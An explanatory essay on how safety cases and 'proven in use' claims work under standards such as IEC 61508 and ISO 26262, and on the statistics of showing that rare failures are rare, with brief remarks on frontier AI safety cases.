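# How safety arguments for novel systems fail when no prior-use evidence exists

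## What is a safety argument, and what does past use add to it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Firms that build or run aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous machinery write one before a major decision, usually whether to put the system into service, and a regulator or other reviewer then checks it for flaws. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Much of the evidence normally comes from past use, such as failure counts for a type of pump or engine that has run for years. Engineers call the log of operating time, conditions and failures a service record. A new technology has no service record, so its makers have to rely on other evidence.

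A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, so each new one has almost no history of use. Developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind now provide for safety cases in their safety policies because they need to explain why a model that might help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon is safe enough to release. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that an explicit argument also makes the weak points of a risk assessment easier to find.

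### Claim, argument, evidence

Writers on safety cases mostly repeat the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, which comes from the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56. Under this definition, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe in a given application and environment.

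A hypothetical dairy heats milk under pressure in a steel vessel. A sensor measures the pressure, and a small controller opens a relief valve to let steam out when the reading exceeds a limit of 6 bar. If the valve stays shut, the vessel can burst.

The claim is that, on this vessel and with this product, the valve will fail to open on fewer than one in a thousand demands (occasions when it should open). The evidence consists of results from 500 openings on a test bench, a calculation of how fast the spring wears, and a year's maintenance logs from other dairies, where a hundred valves of this type opened on all 2,000 demands. The argument connects this evidence to the claim. It has to include, for instance, the premises that the bench used steam at the right pressure, that the other dairies heat their vessels about as fast as this one does, and that staff there would have noticed and recorded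 a stuck valve. Any of these premises can be false even if every number in the evidence is correct.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues say the central duty of a safety argument is to explain how the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published safety case framework for frontier AI that omits this explanation and rests the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence. Buhl and colleagues also list the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, as a separate part. In the dairy's case, the scope is the phrase "on this vessel and with this product", which is easy to skip.

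### Wear and mistakes

The harm is the burst vessel, and the hazard is the state that can lead to it, a pressure above 6 bar with the valve shut. Much of this vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The dairy therefore does not have to show that its vessel can never burst.

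The valve can fail in two ways. The first is a random hardware failure, which comes from physical degradation, such as a corroded spring or a broken sensor wire. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will fail this way, but across many valves the rate is steady enough for an engineer to estimate. Ladkin (2018) quotes the standard's clauses in *Systematic and random error in systems* and glosses random hardware failure as "your kit breaks".

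Or the programmer of the controller may have made a mistake. Suppose the controller averages the last ten seconds of readings to smooth out noise, and therefore reacts too late when the pressure climbs very fast. The valve works properly when the pressure climbs slowly, but it fails on every fast climb even though nothing has worn out, and a replacement from the same factory behaves identically. This is a systematic fault, a mistake in specification, design or software that causes failure every time the triggering conditions occur. Ordinary repair usually leaves it in place, so somebody has to change the design, the procedure or whatever else was wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in their lecture slides *Failures and Failure Classification* that a system proved free of systematic faults under some conditions may still have them under others, which matters for any argument from past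 use.

Engineers can estimate the rate of failures caused by corrosion, but IEC 61508 acknowledges that the probability of failures caused by mistakes "cannot in general be quantified". The standard still allows a developer who has met all its requirements to claim that the target failure rate has been achieved. This is odd, because for failures caused by mistakes, the claimed rate is then based on how carefully people worked rather than on a count of failures.

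The target is a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Fowler (2022) reproduces the table of bands for each level in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*. One column applies to functions that act only occasionally, as the relief valve does, and the other to functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
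|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The dairy's claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand demands is therefore a SIL 3 claim. (Carmakers have a parallel scale, ASIL A to D.) Fowler stresses the standard's note that a SIL is not a property of a component. A valve labelled "SIL 3" can at best support a SIL 3 function, and somebody still has to examine the vessel, the plant and the people around it.

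### The mix of conditions

How often a systematic fault causes a failure depends on how often its trigger occurs. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a program's operational profile as the inputs it receives and their relative frequencies. In the paper's simplest model, the expected number of failures after running time τ is μ(τ) = λτ, where the failure rate λ is constant. The model holds only while the software and its operational profile stay the same.

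The dairy valve shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose that one in 5,000 of the demands logged at the dairies is a fast pressure climb. The averaging mistake then causes failure with probability 0.0002 per demand, which is within the SIL 3 band. The chance of 2,000 demands passing without a failure is 0.9998 to the power of 2,000, or about 67 per cent, so a clean log is the likelier result even with the fault present. Now suppose the supplier sells the same valve, unchanged, to a condensed-milk plant where one demand in twenty is a fast climb. The probability of failure per demand rises to 0.05, which is in the SIL 1 band, and the valve is slightly more likely than not to stick within its first fourteen demands.

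### Four sources of evidence

Evidence for a safety case can come from past use, testing, analysis of the design, or similarity to another system with a known record.

Testing lets engineers choose the conditions. Musa and Ackerman advise them to draw test cases in proportion to the operational profile, because the failure rate in the laboratory should then match the rate in the field. This works only to the extent that the profile, which a person wrote, is accurate. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, calls the wider difficulty a problem of relevance. Testers have to judge whether a test resembles the world in every way that matters, and they cannot rigorously check that judgement. His example is the test in which US regulators fire birds from a cannon into a jet engine at full power. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture, and specialists still dispute the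 right species, number and speed.

Analysis can support failure probabilities too low for any test to demonstrate. If each of two independent valves has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Two copies of the dairy's controller contain the same averaging mistake and will both react too late to the same fast climb, so the second copy gives no protection against that fault.

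An argument from similarity uses another system's record as evidence. Downer argues that, whatever their paperwork suggests, aviation regulators actually look at how earlier airliners performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable. He reasons that the official predictions, on the order of one failure in a billion hours for a critical system, have mostly come true even though tests and models are too uncertain to have produced them. His account explains why manufacturers held back fly-by-wire controls and composite materials, despite their commercial appeal, until military aircraft had flown with them for decades, though the models may be better than he allows.

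Only use exposes a system to conditions that nobody thought to test, because in testing, analysis and comparison a person decides what to look at. The makers of the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, had run pressurisation tests on it, but the tests failed to reproduce some of the variables that mattered. Engineers learned that stress fractures were forming at the corners of the rectangular windows only after two aircraft were lost, in 1953 and 1954. Downer describes a "march of nines" in a later essay, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To get from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, engineers have to allow for events ten times as obscure, and each further step makes it more likely that they have missed some combination of events. A fleet that flies for enough hours will meet such combinations whether or not anyone has imagined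 them.

To learn from past use, somebody must record the hours of use as well as the failures, which is why Musa and Ackerman suggest building usage meters into products and encouraging customers to report minor faults. A long record can also mislead, as it did the people who wrote the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft that had been flying for thirty years.

### Four kinds of novelty

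Engineers call a system new in several different situations, and the service record has a different gap in each.

A new technology is the clearest case, because it has no record of use. Among airliners, Concorde came close to this, with its own wing shape, alloys, cruising height and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and by Downer's figures they made about 50,000 flights, compared with some 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period. People remember Concorde as safe because it had one serious accident in 27 years, but Downer estimates that this crash, in 2000, left it an order of magnitude less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for an accident rate, and even after 27 years Concorde had not flown enough to establish how safe it was.

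A new function inside an old system is harder to spot because the system already has a long record. Suppose the valve's supplier sends out a software update that closes the valve again as soon as the pressure starts to fall, to save steam. The 2,000 logged demands are not evidence about that function, since the code did not exist when they happened. They are also weaker evidence for the old function now, because the new code can shut a valve that ought to be open. MCAS, the automatic nose-down function that Boeing added to the 737 MAX, is an example of a new function in an old system. Downer observes that regulators can require more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but they can never perfectly define a light modification.

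An old system may also be used in a new setting. Its record is then real but describes a different mix of conditions. When American infantry began fighting in Vietnam, for example, the humidity and changed habits of discipline undermined much of the reliability data on their rifles. Yet these are also the cases where engineers most want to rely on the record. Schäbe and Braband (2015) write in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that the need for such arguments, which treat past operation as proof of safety, arises when a product with a service history is to be used in an environment other than the one it was developed for.

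In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much past driving adds to confidence in a self-driving car that has driven a city's streets through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. They assume an assessor who is 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one driving scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. They use the least favourable set of prior beliefs that fits those judgements. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises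 the figure to about 89.9 per cent, with diminishing returns. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as roughly 120 summer ones.

The old driving therefore counts for little in the new setting, even though the weather there is better. It counts at all only if the new setting is judged to be no worse, and nobody could honestly make that judgement about the condensed-milk plant. The method also assumes that the car hasn't changed; Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

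The last kind of novelty is a much larger scale of use. Suppose the same valve and software were used at dairies just like those in the log, but with 200,000 valves instead of a hundred. At 20 demands per valve each year, the averaging mistake would cause, on average, one failure every two and a half years among the original hundred. The larger fleet would meet four million demands a year and have about 800 failures. The old record is still relevant in every respect, but it is too short to show failures that are routine at the new scale. Growth on that scale usually changes the setting too, because it tends to bring in customers unlike the original ones, some of them with fast-heating vessels.

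## What do industrial standards demand before "proven in use" counts?

Many safety standards let manufacturers who reuse a component count its past operation as evidence of safety. This claim, usually called "proven in use", is that the component is safe enough because its operating records show few or no dangerous failures in the same configuration and comparable conditions. The standards set requirements for the claim because even a genuine record may come from an older version, a gentler setting or a much smaller fleet.

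Most proven-in-use claims start from a practical difficulty. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a short guide from an industry group, mentions plant owners who need safety data for parts they already use, and designers who cannot find a device assessed against IEC 61508. It warns them that the requirements for claiming "proven in use" instead are "very demanding".

### IEC 61508

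In IEC 61508, proven in use addresses mistakes, and wear only indirectly. The manufacturer must use operating experience with one specific configuration of a component to show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses the component to reach its safety integrity level. Manufacturers normally argue this by showing that their development process followed the standard (route 1S). Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that proven in use (route 2S) is for components that were developed without following the standard but have since built up a lot of operating experience.

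Clause 7.4.10 of Part 2 requires the component to have a clearly restricted and specified function. It also requires the manufacturer to identify the exact configuration that produced the record, show that the earlier conditions of use were the same as the planned ones or sufficiently close, and show that dangerous failures stayed below the target rate. If the conditions differ at all, the manufacturer has to analyse what the difference could do and test for it. The clause doesn't list which differences matter, but Analog Devices suggests a different temperature range, a faster clock, a power supply whose voltage rises more quickly, or a different spread of input values. The condensed-milk plant, where pressure climbed quickly, would be an example of the last.

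All of this depends on the quality of the log. The 61508 Association's minimum includes device hours, firmware revisions, evidence about the manufacturer's quality control, and a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. (A relief valve that opens for no reason has failed safely, while one that sticks shut has failed dangerously.) Analog Devices lists several ways real logs go wrong. Hours calculated from calendar time include spares sitting in a warehouse, a backup channel hides the failure of the main one, and users put up with a glitch without reporting it. These errors overstate operating time or undercount failures.

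Route 2S is easy to confuse with route 2H, which also relies on field data but concerns hardware. Designers normally work out how much redundancy a system needs from the share of its failures that are safe or detectable. Under route 2H they may instead use field failure rates from similar applications, with at least 90 per cent confidence, and then apply a fixed minimum of redundancy for each safety integrity level. Route 2H therefore covers the corroded spring and route 2S covers the averaging mistake in the dairy's controller, and satisfying one route does not help a manufacturer satisfy the other. Omron, which makes industrial controllers, tells its customers that proven in use cannot replace the redundancy rules, the calculation of random hardware failures or the requirements for what a system does when it detects a fault.

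Annex D of Part 7 advises how long the record should be but sets no requirement. If a component has never failed, showing with 95 per cent confidence that it meets its target failure rate takes an exposure of about three divided by that rate.

| Level | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
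| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The dairy wanted to make a SIL 3 claim, and its logs held 2,000 clean demands. By this table they support SIL 1.

Only the relevant part of an operating history counts towards these totals. In the superseded first edition of the annex, IEC gives the example of a program with at least 7.5 million recorded runs at several installations. An estimated one run in a hundred meets the statistical conditions, so the engineer may count 75,000 runs.

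Sources disagree on these thresholds. The figures above assume the strict end of each SIL band, while Schäbe and Braband use the lenient end and put the SIL 1 threshold at 300,000 hours, a tenth of the figure above. Analog Devices justifies the strict reading on the grounds that a component is usually only one part of a safety function, so it should use up only about a tenth of the function's failure allowance. The 2003 edition of EN 50129, a railway signalling standard, is far less demanding than Annex D, which asks for three thousand times as many hours for SIL 4. Schäbe and Braband report that EN 50129 recommends one million hours and two years of experience for both SIL 3 and SIL 4, without further explanation.

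Schäbe and Braband apply the idea to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without a flaw by the day before the first incident. This estimate is generous because it counts each treatment as an hour, yet it is only a sixth of the lenient SIL 1 threshold. One of the faults occurred only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, which took practice. The mix of inputs had therefore changed because the staff got faster, and comparing sites or software versions would not have revealed the change.

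A 2016 IEC technical specification limited proven-in-use claims for software to SIL 1 and SIL 2. The main standard had left a gap because its software part refers to clause 7.4.10 for the conditions, but that clause is in Part 2, which excludes software.

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. The final vote on the third closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists it as in development, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives its expected date as early 2027. The new edition revises Annex D, which IEC recast in the 2025 draft as guidance on statistics for software already in service, with a passage on when operating history is an effective guide to future use. The draft of Part 2 also adds "systematic safety integrity" and "Route 2s" to the title of clause 7.4.10, which may help some readers avoid confusing Route 2s with route 2H.

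### ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and clause 14 of its Part 8 covers parts that carmakers carry over from one vehicle to the next. The worked example in the guideline part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), follows the steps of the argument in order, defining the candidate, analysing the changes and then checking the hours of use.

The candidate is whatever the carmaker wants credit for, such as a whole system, a circuit or a piece of software. The carmaker documents its exact version, what it did in earlier vehicles and which safety requirements applied to it there. The change analysis covers every alteration to the candidate since the observation began and every difference between the old use and the new one. It includes changes to configuration and calibration data, which can alter a car's behaviour as much as changes to code can. For each change, the carmaker must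 either show that it does not alter safety-related behaviour or develop the affected part under the ordinary rules.

The last requirement is enough hours of use. The clause limits the rate of "observable incidents", meaning failures reported to the manufacturer that the candidate caused and that could have violated a safety goal. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012) gives the example of an airbag, which must not deploy unless a crash requires it. The limit is one incident in 10 million hours for ASIL A, one in 100 million for ASIL B and C, and one in a billion for ASIL D. To meet the limit at the 70 per cent confidence that the standard requires, a candidate with no incidents needs 1.2 times as many hours, which is 12 million for ASIL A, 120 million for B and C, and 1.2 billion for D. If each car drives 400 hours a year, three million cars would take a year to reach 1.2 billion hours. A single incident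 roughly doubles the hours needed. A car's hours also count only once it has been under observation for longer than an average year's driving.

At IEC 61508's 95 per cent confidence level, the ASIL D figure would be 3 billion hours. Analog Devices points to another difference, which seems to me more important when comparing the numbers.

IEC 61508 uses operating hours to show that a component is sufficiently free of design mistakes, while ISO 26262 uses them to show only that its total failure rate, from design mistakes and wear combined, is low enough.

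Schlummer (2012), in a German doctoral thesis on proven-in-use arguments in the car industry, examined the automotive clause when it was new and proposed a replacement procedure that starts from how a part behaves in the field. For one model range, Schlummer worked out separate mileage distributions for dozens of variants, such as diesel estates and four-wheel-drive saloons. Estimating operating hours can take this much work because a carmaker knows how many cars it sold much better than how long each one ran.

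The 2012 guideline exempts systems that were already on the market or in development when ISO 26262 appeared, without requiring a count of their operating hours. If a carmaker later alters one of these systems, only the modification has to follow the standard.

### Process plants, aircraft and railways

IEC 61511, which applies to safety systems in process plants such as refineries, uses the term "prior use". The current edition, included in IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017. The plant's operator may delegate the assessment to a supplier but remains responsible for it. The operator needs evidence of the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, of the device's performance in a similar operating environment, and of a sufficient volume of experience, though there is no fixed number of hours.

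DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, allows "product service history" as an alternative way to earn some certification credit. An applicant has to show that the software was under configuration control throughout, that people reported problems reliably, and that the earlier environment is relevant to the new one. The decision also depends on the length of the history, the error rate and the effect of any modifications. The applicant and the certification authority agree on the amount of credit case by case.

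EU Regulation 402/2013, on risk assessment for changes to railways, allows the record to come from another system. A railway company can accept a hazard by comparing its new system with a "reference system" that has similar functions and interfaces and runs in similar operating and environmental conditions. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and it must still qualify for approval in the country concerned, so an old signalling system that today's authorities would refuse can't serve as a reference, even if its record is spotless.

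| Clause | What must be the same | What somebody must record | Exposure needed | What a modification does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, route 2S | Exact configuration; conditions of use the same or sufficiently close | Hours or demands, dangerous failures, versions | 30 million clean hours for SIL 2, 300 million for SIL 3 (advice, 95% confidence) | Triggers an impact analysis; changed software usually needs a new record |
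| ISO 26262-8, clause 14 | Version and calibration of the candidate; comparable use | Vehicle hours, observable incidents, all changes | 12 million clean hours for ASIL A, 120 million for B and C, 1.2 billion for D | Ends the claim for any part whose safety-related behaviour it affects |
| IEC 61511, prior use | Device and revision; similar operating environment | Device hours, safe and dangerous failures, firmware revisions | No fixed figure | Operator must justify continued use of the old evidence |
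| DO-178C, product service history | Software under configuration control; relevant environment | Service time, problem reports, changes | No fixed figure; authority must agree | Applicant must show that the earlier history still applies |
| EU 402/2013, reference system | Similar functions, interfaces, operation and environment | Enough to show an acceptable level of safety | No fixed figure | Company must show that the deviating system is at least as safe |

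### A brake controller receives an update

Suppose half a million cars carry the same electronic brake controller and each drives 400 hours a year. After a little over a year, the carmaker has 200 million countable hours and no incidents. Under ISO 26262, this is comfortably enough for ASIL B or C, but only a sixth of the hours required for ASIL D, the level braking functions often carry. Under IEC 61508, it is enough for SIL 2 but not SIL 3. The supplier then sends out new software that changes how the controller estimates tyre grip on wet roads.

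The circuit board and the valves are unchanged, so the record of their random hardware failures still applies unless the new program pulses the valves more often. In that case, the seals will wear faster than they did during those 200 million hours, and the engineers have to work out how much faster.

The new grip estimate has no record of prior use, so it needs development and testing under the ordinary rules, as it would in a new product.

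The difficult case is unchanged code, such as the routine that converts a requested braking force into valve pressure. It has run for 200 million hours without an incident, but it now receives its requests from the new estimator. Reused code like this caused Ariane 5 to fail on its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused an entire subsystem from Ariane 4 and, as Schäbe and Braband recount, had reduced the testing because of the earlier flights. The code did not protect several variables against overflow because, on Ariane 4, their values could not grow large enough to overflow. Ariane 5 accelerated harder sideways, so a variable overflowed and crashed both the main computer and its backup. Even all 116 missions that Ariane 4 flew up to 2003, at roughly an hour each, would have been far too short a record for any SIL. A longer record would not have helped, because no Ariane 4 flight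 could produce the input that caused the failure.

The old routine's history is still useful as supporting evidence for the brake controller if the engineers can show that the routine's inputs stay within the range it has already encountered, and that the new code cannot delay it or overwrite its memory. But the controller as a whole no longer counts as proven in use. According to Schäbe and Braband, even a bug fix usually makes the result a different component.

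The fleet could collect another 120 million hours in about seven months, but the minimum observation period means the supplier could not make a new claim for more than a year. If the supplier updates the software every quarter, each version gathers only about 50 million hours and none qualifies. These requirements therefore give a supplier who finds a small fault a reason not to fix it.

Machine learning makes the conflict sharper. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that the conditions require identical software, an identical chip and a long history of use, which can prevent developers from quickly improving a component by retraining it. Retraining also tends to change parameters throughout a model, so there may be no unchanged routine whose history could carry over. The third edition of IEC 61508 will not resolve this. The draft of Part 1 sorts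 AI software into classes. The standard applies to class I, and to class II only with additional requirements. For class III, safety integrity levels apply only to the hardware that runs the software.

### The dispute over software

Engineers disagree about whether these clauses suit software at all. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) describes a case from his work for the US nuclear regulator. A company wanted to put its software into new power reactors and argued that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure. Loebl had to find grounds for accepting or rejecting that argument. A single installation that runs continuously for fifty years collects only about 440,000 hours. Seven such installations would be needed to reach the SIL 1 figure in Annex D, and nearly 700 to reach SIL 3.

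Loebl was replying to Ladkin, who considered the 2010 conditions for software too lax. Ladkin belonged to a German group that had just drafted replacements. The group tried to spell out when past failures can predict future ones. Future use must have the same statistical properties as the recorded use, and the record must be accurate. Ladkin had first hoped to treat a program as a machine with a finite number of states, but gave up because ambiguous programming languages and optimising compilers make it uncertain how the running program will behave. Statisticians also have no mature method for checking from the outside whether a program behaves like such a machine.

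Other objections are to using a failure rate at all. Analog Devices reports that some engineers accept no rate of systematic failures and want the manufacturer to fix the cause and restart the count from zero. Loebl's notes add that software can meet its specification exactly and still destroy the vehicle, as on Ariane 5. In that case, a log of departures from the specification will show no failures before the accident.

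Schäbe and Braband defend the use of statistics for software. They accept that a program is deterministic, but argue that its inputs arrive more or less at random and so trigger its faults at random. If the faults are rare and independent of each other, and the conditions stay steady, failures occur at a constant average rate and the usual statistical calculations apply. They object that earlier models placed needlessly restrictive requirements on software. In their view, committees should ask only for the minimum: a representative environment, a record of every failure, and a record of all time in use. They add that assessors should make sure manufacturers meet these requirements.

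Both camps require a stable environment and an accurate log, and they disagree mainly about how often these conditions are met. The critics have the better examples, and two of them, the Therac-25 and Ariane 5, come from Schäbe and Braband's own paper. The theorem is sound, but a manufacturer cannot use the failure count to show that the theorem's assumptions hold. Someone has to establish separately that future inputs will resemble past ones.

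IEC's 2016 specification is a compromise between the two positions. It allows "proven in use" arguments for software only up to SIL 2, and requires a proper specification of the software and a description of its previous use. According to its notes, hidden internal states can change what a program does even when the version and conditions match exactly. A brake controller's inputs will often include both analogue data and a clock signal, either of which, according to the notes, may make proof difficult.

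## How much failure-free use would show that a rare failure is rare?

The dairy's valve had a 67 per cent chance of completing 2,000 demands without a failure, even with a mistake in its controller. The thresholds in the standards come from reversing that calculation to find how long a record must be before a bad system would probably have failed at least once.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). An engineer who wants confidence C that the true rate is below r needs a record so long that a system failing at rate r would have had a chance of only 1 − C of producing it. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives:

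t = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 per cent confidence, the multiplier −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so showing a rate below one failure in 100 million hours takes about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years for a single device. ISO 26262 uses 70 per cent confidence, where −ln(0.3) is about 1.2, which gives its figure of 120 million hours for ASIL B and C. For a system that acts on demand, the same formula gives the number of demands. If the record includes failures, the calculation uses the chi-squared distribution, which Analog Devices works through. At 95 per cent confidence, one failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7.

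The 95 per cent means that an engineer who applied this test to 1,000 systems that all failed at rate r would wrongly pass about 50 of them. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below r.

### Why testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours for a critical system isn't excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure of a given critical system over thirty years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

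In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar target by experiment. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single test rig and 114 years with 10,000 rigs. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

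Testers can instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would need about 17 fixes to reach one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last of those faults would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in service and the testers ran it a thousand times faster. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it removes less risk.

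Another way to avoid such long testing is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, the chance that the vote fails in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as one in 100. Butler and Finelli object that engineers can't measure independence well enough to know which figure applies, because they would have to count the times two versions fail together, which must be as rare as failures of the whole system.

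Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian approach, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and revises it with evidence. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the rate, the probability that software will run for another t hours without failure, after t₀ failure-free hours, is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. The observer needs 19,000 failure-free hours to be 95 per cent sure of another 1,000, and a billion to have even odds of another billion.

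An observer who starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable needs less failure-free use, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe in those odds before they start testing.

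Such a belief could come from the record of the people or methods that produced the software. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five successes, that probability is six in seven, which leaves a 14 per cent chance of failure. The same calculation applies to an AI developer who trusts a new model because five earlier ones behaved well. Littlewood and Strigini think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones.

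Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by the argument in a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They accept that fast computers now make very long simulated tests feasible, but say the doubt is then about whether to trust the simulator and the test oracle (the means of judging whether each output is correct). They also deny that they ever set a numerical limit on what testing can show, though others often attribute one to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

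### Starting from a belief that somebody can defend

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the formula to driverless cars. The death rate for American drivers in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe. Showing that it was 20 per cent safer would take about 5 billion miles, given that some deaths would occur. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from these figures and ask how much other evidence could reduce the required mileage.

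An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has good grounds for so many numbers. Analysts usually pick a convenient probability distribution, which adds assumptions they never meant to make. With few or no failures in the data, those assumptions can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only beliefs the assessor can defend, and takes the least favourable answer given by any distribution that fits them. As the assessor justifies more of the distribution, the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

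In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any driving on public roads, that the car has met an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The least favourable curve puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at the goal. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the human death rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is:

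0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−1.08n / 100 million))

This reaches 95 per cent confidence in the goal after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

Ten million failure-free miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90 per cent to about 90.9 per cent, so somebody still has to justify the initial 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. They also suggest basing the belief on a simple backup that can bring the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The second suggestion seems to me more useful for a new technology, which has few similar systems to count.

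A failure also greatly increases the number of miles the method requires. In one comparison, after a single death, the classical calculation requires 243 million miles and the conservative one requires 3.9 billion. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about whether the system is safer than that.

### Four assumptions

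All these calculations assume that each hour or demand is independent of the others, that the system and its operational profile do not change, and that somebody notices every failure.

Independence can fail even in a large fleet. Analog Devices asks whether 1,000 devices running for 1,000 hours each are equivalent to one device running for a million hours. Suppose the device counts milliseconds and its counter overflows after 50 days. None of the 1,000 devices will reach the overflow, since 1,000 hours is only 42 days, so their combined million hours without failure provide no evidence about this fault. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a longer run of successes can lower an assessor's conservative confidence if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent and has only weak evidence to begin with. This can happen because a long run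 of successes is also what one would expect from tests that mostly repeat each other.

A change to the system starts a new record in principle, as it did for the brake controller, but Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old record still counts. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the necessary 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the second version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, it needs 19 million, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million, far more than the first version did. It can need more because the assessor was 90 per cent certain beforehand that the first version met the engineering goal, but believes only that the second is no worse than the first.

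A different operational profile can change a failure rate, as the earlier example of the condensed-milk plant shows. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment places on software, so nobody could convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

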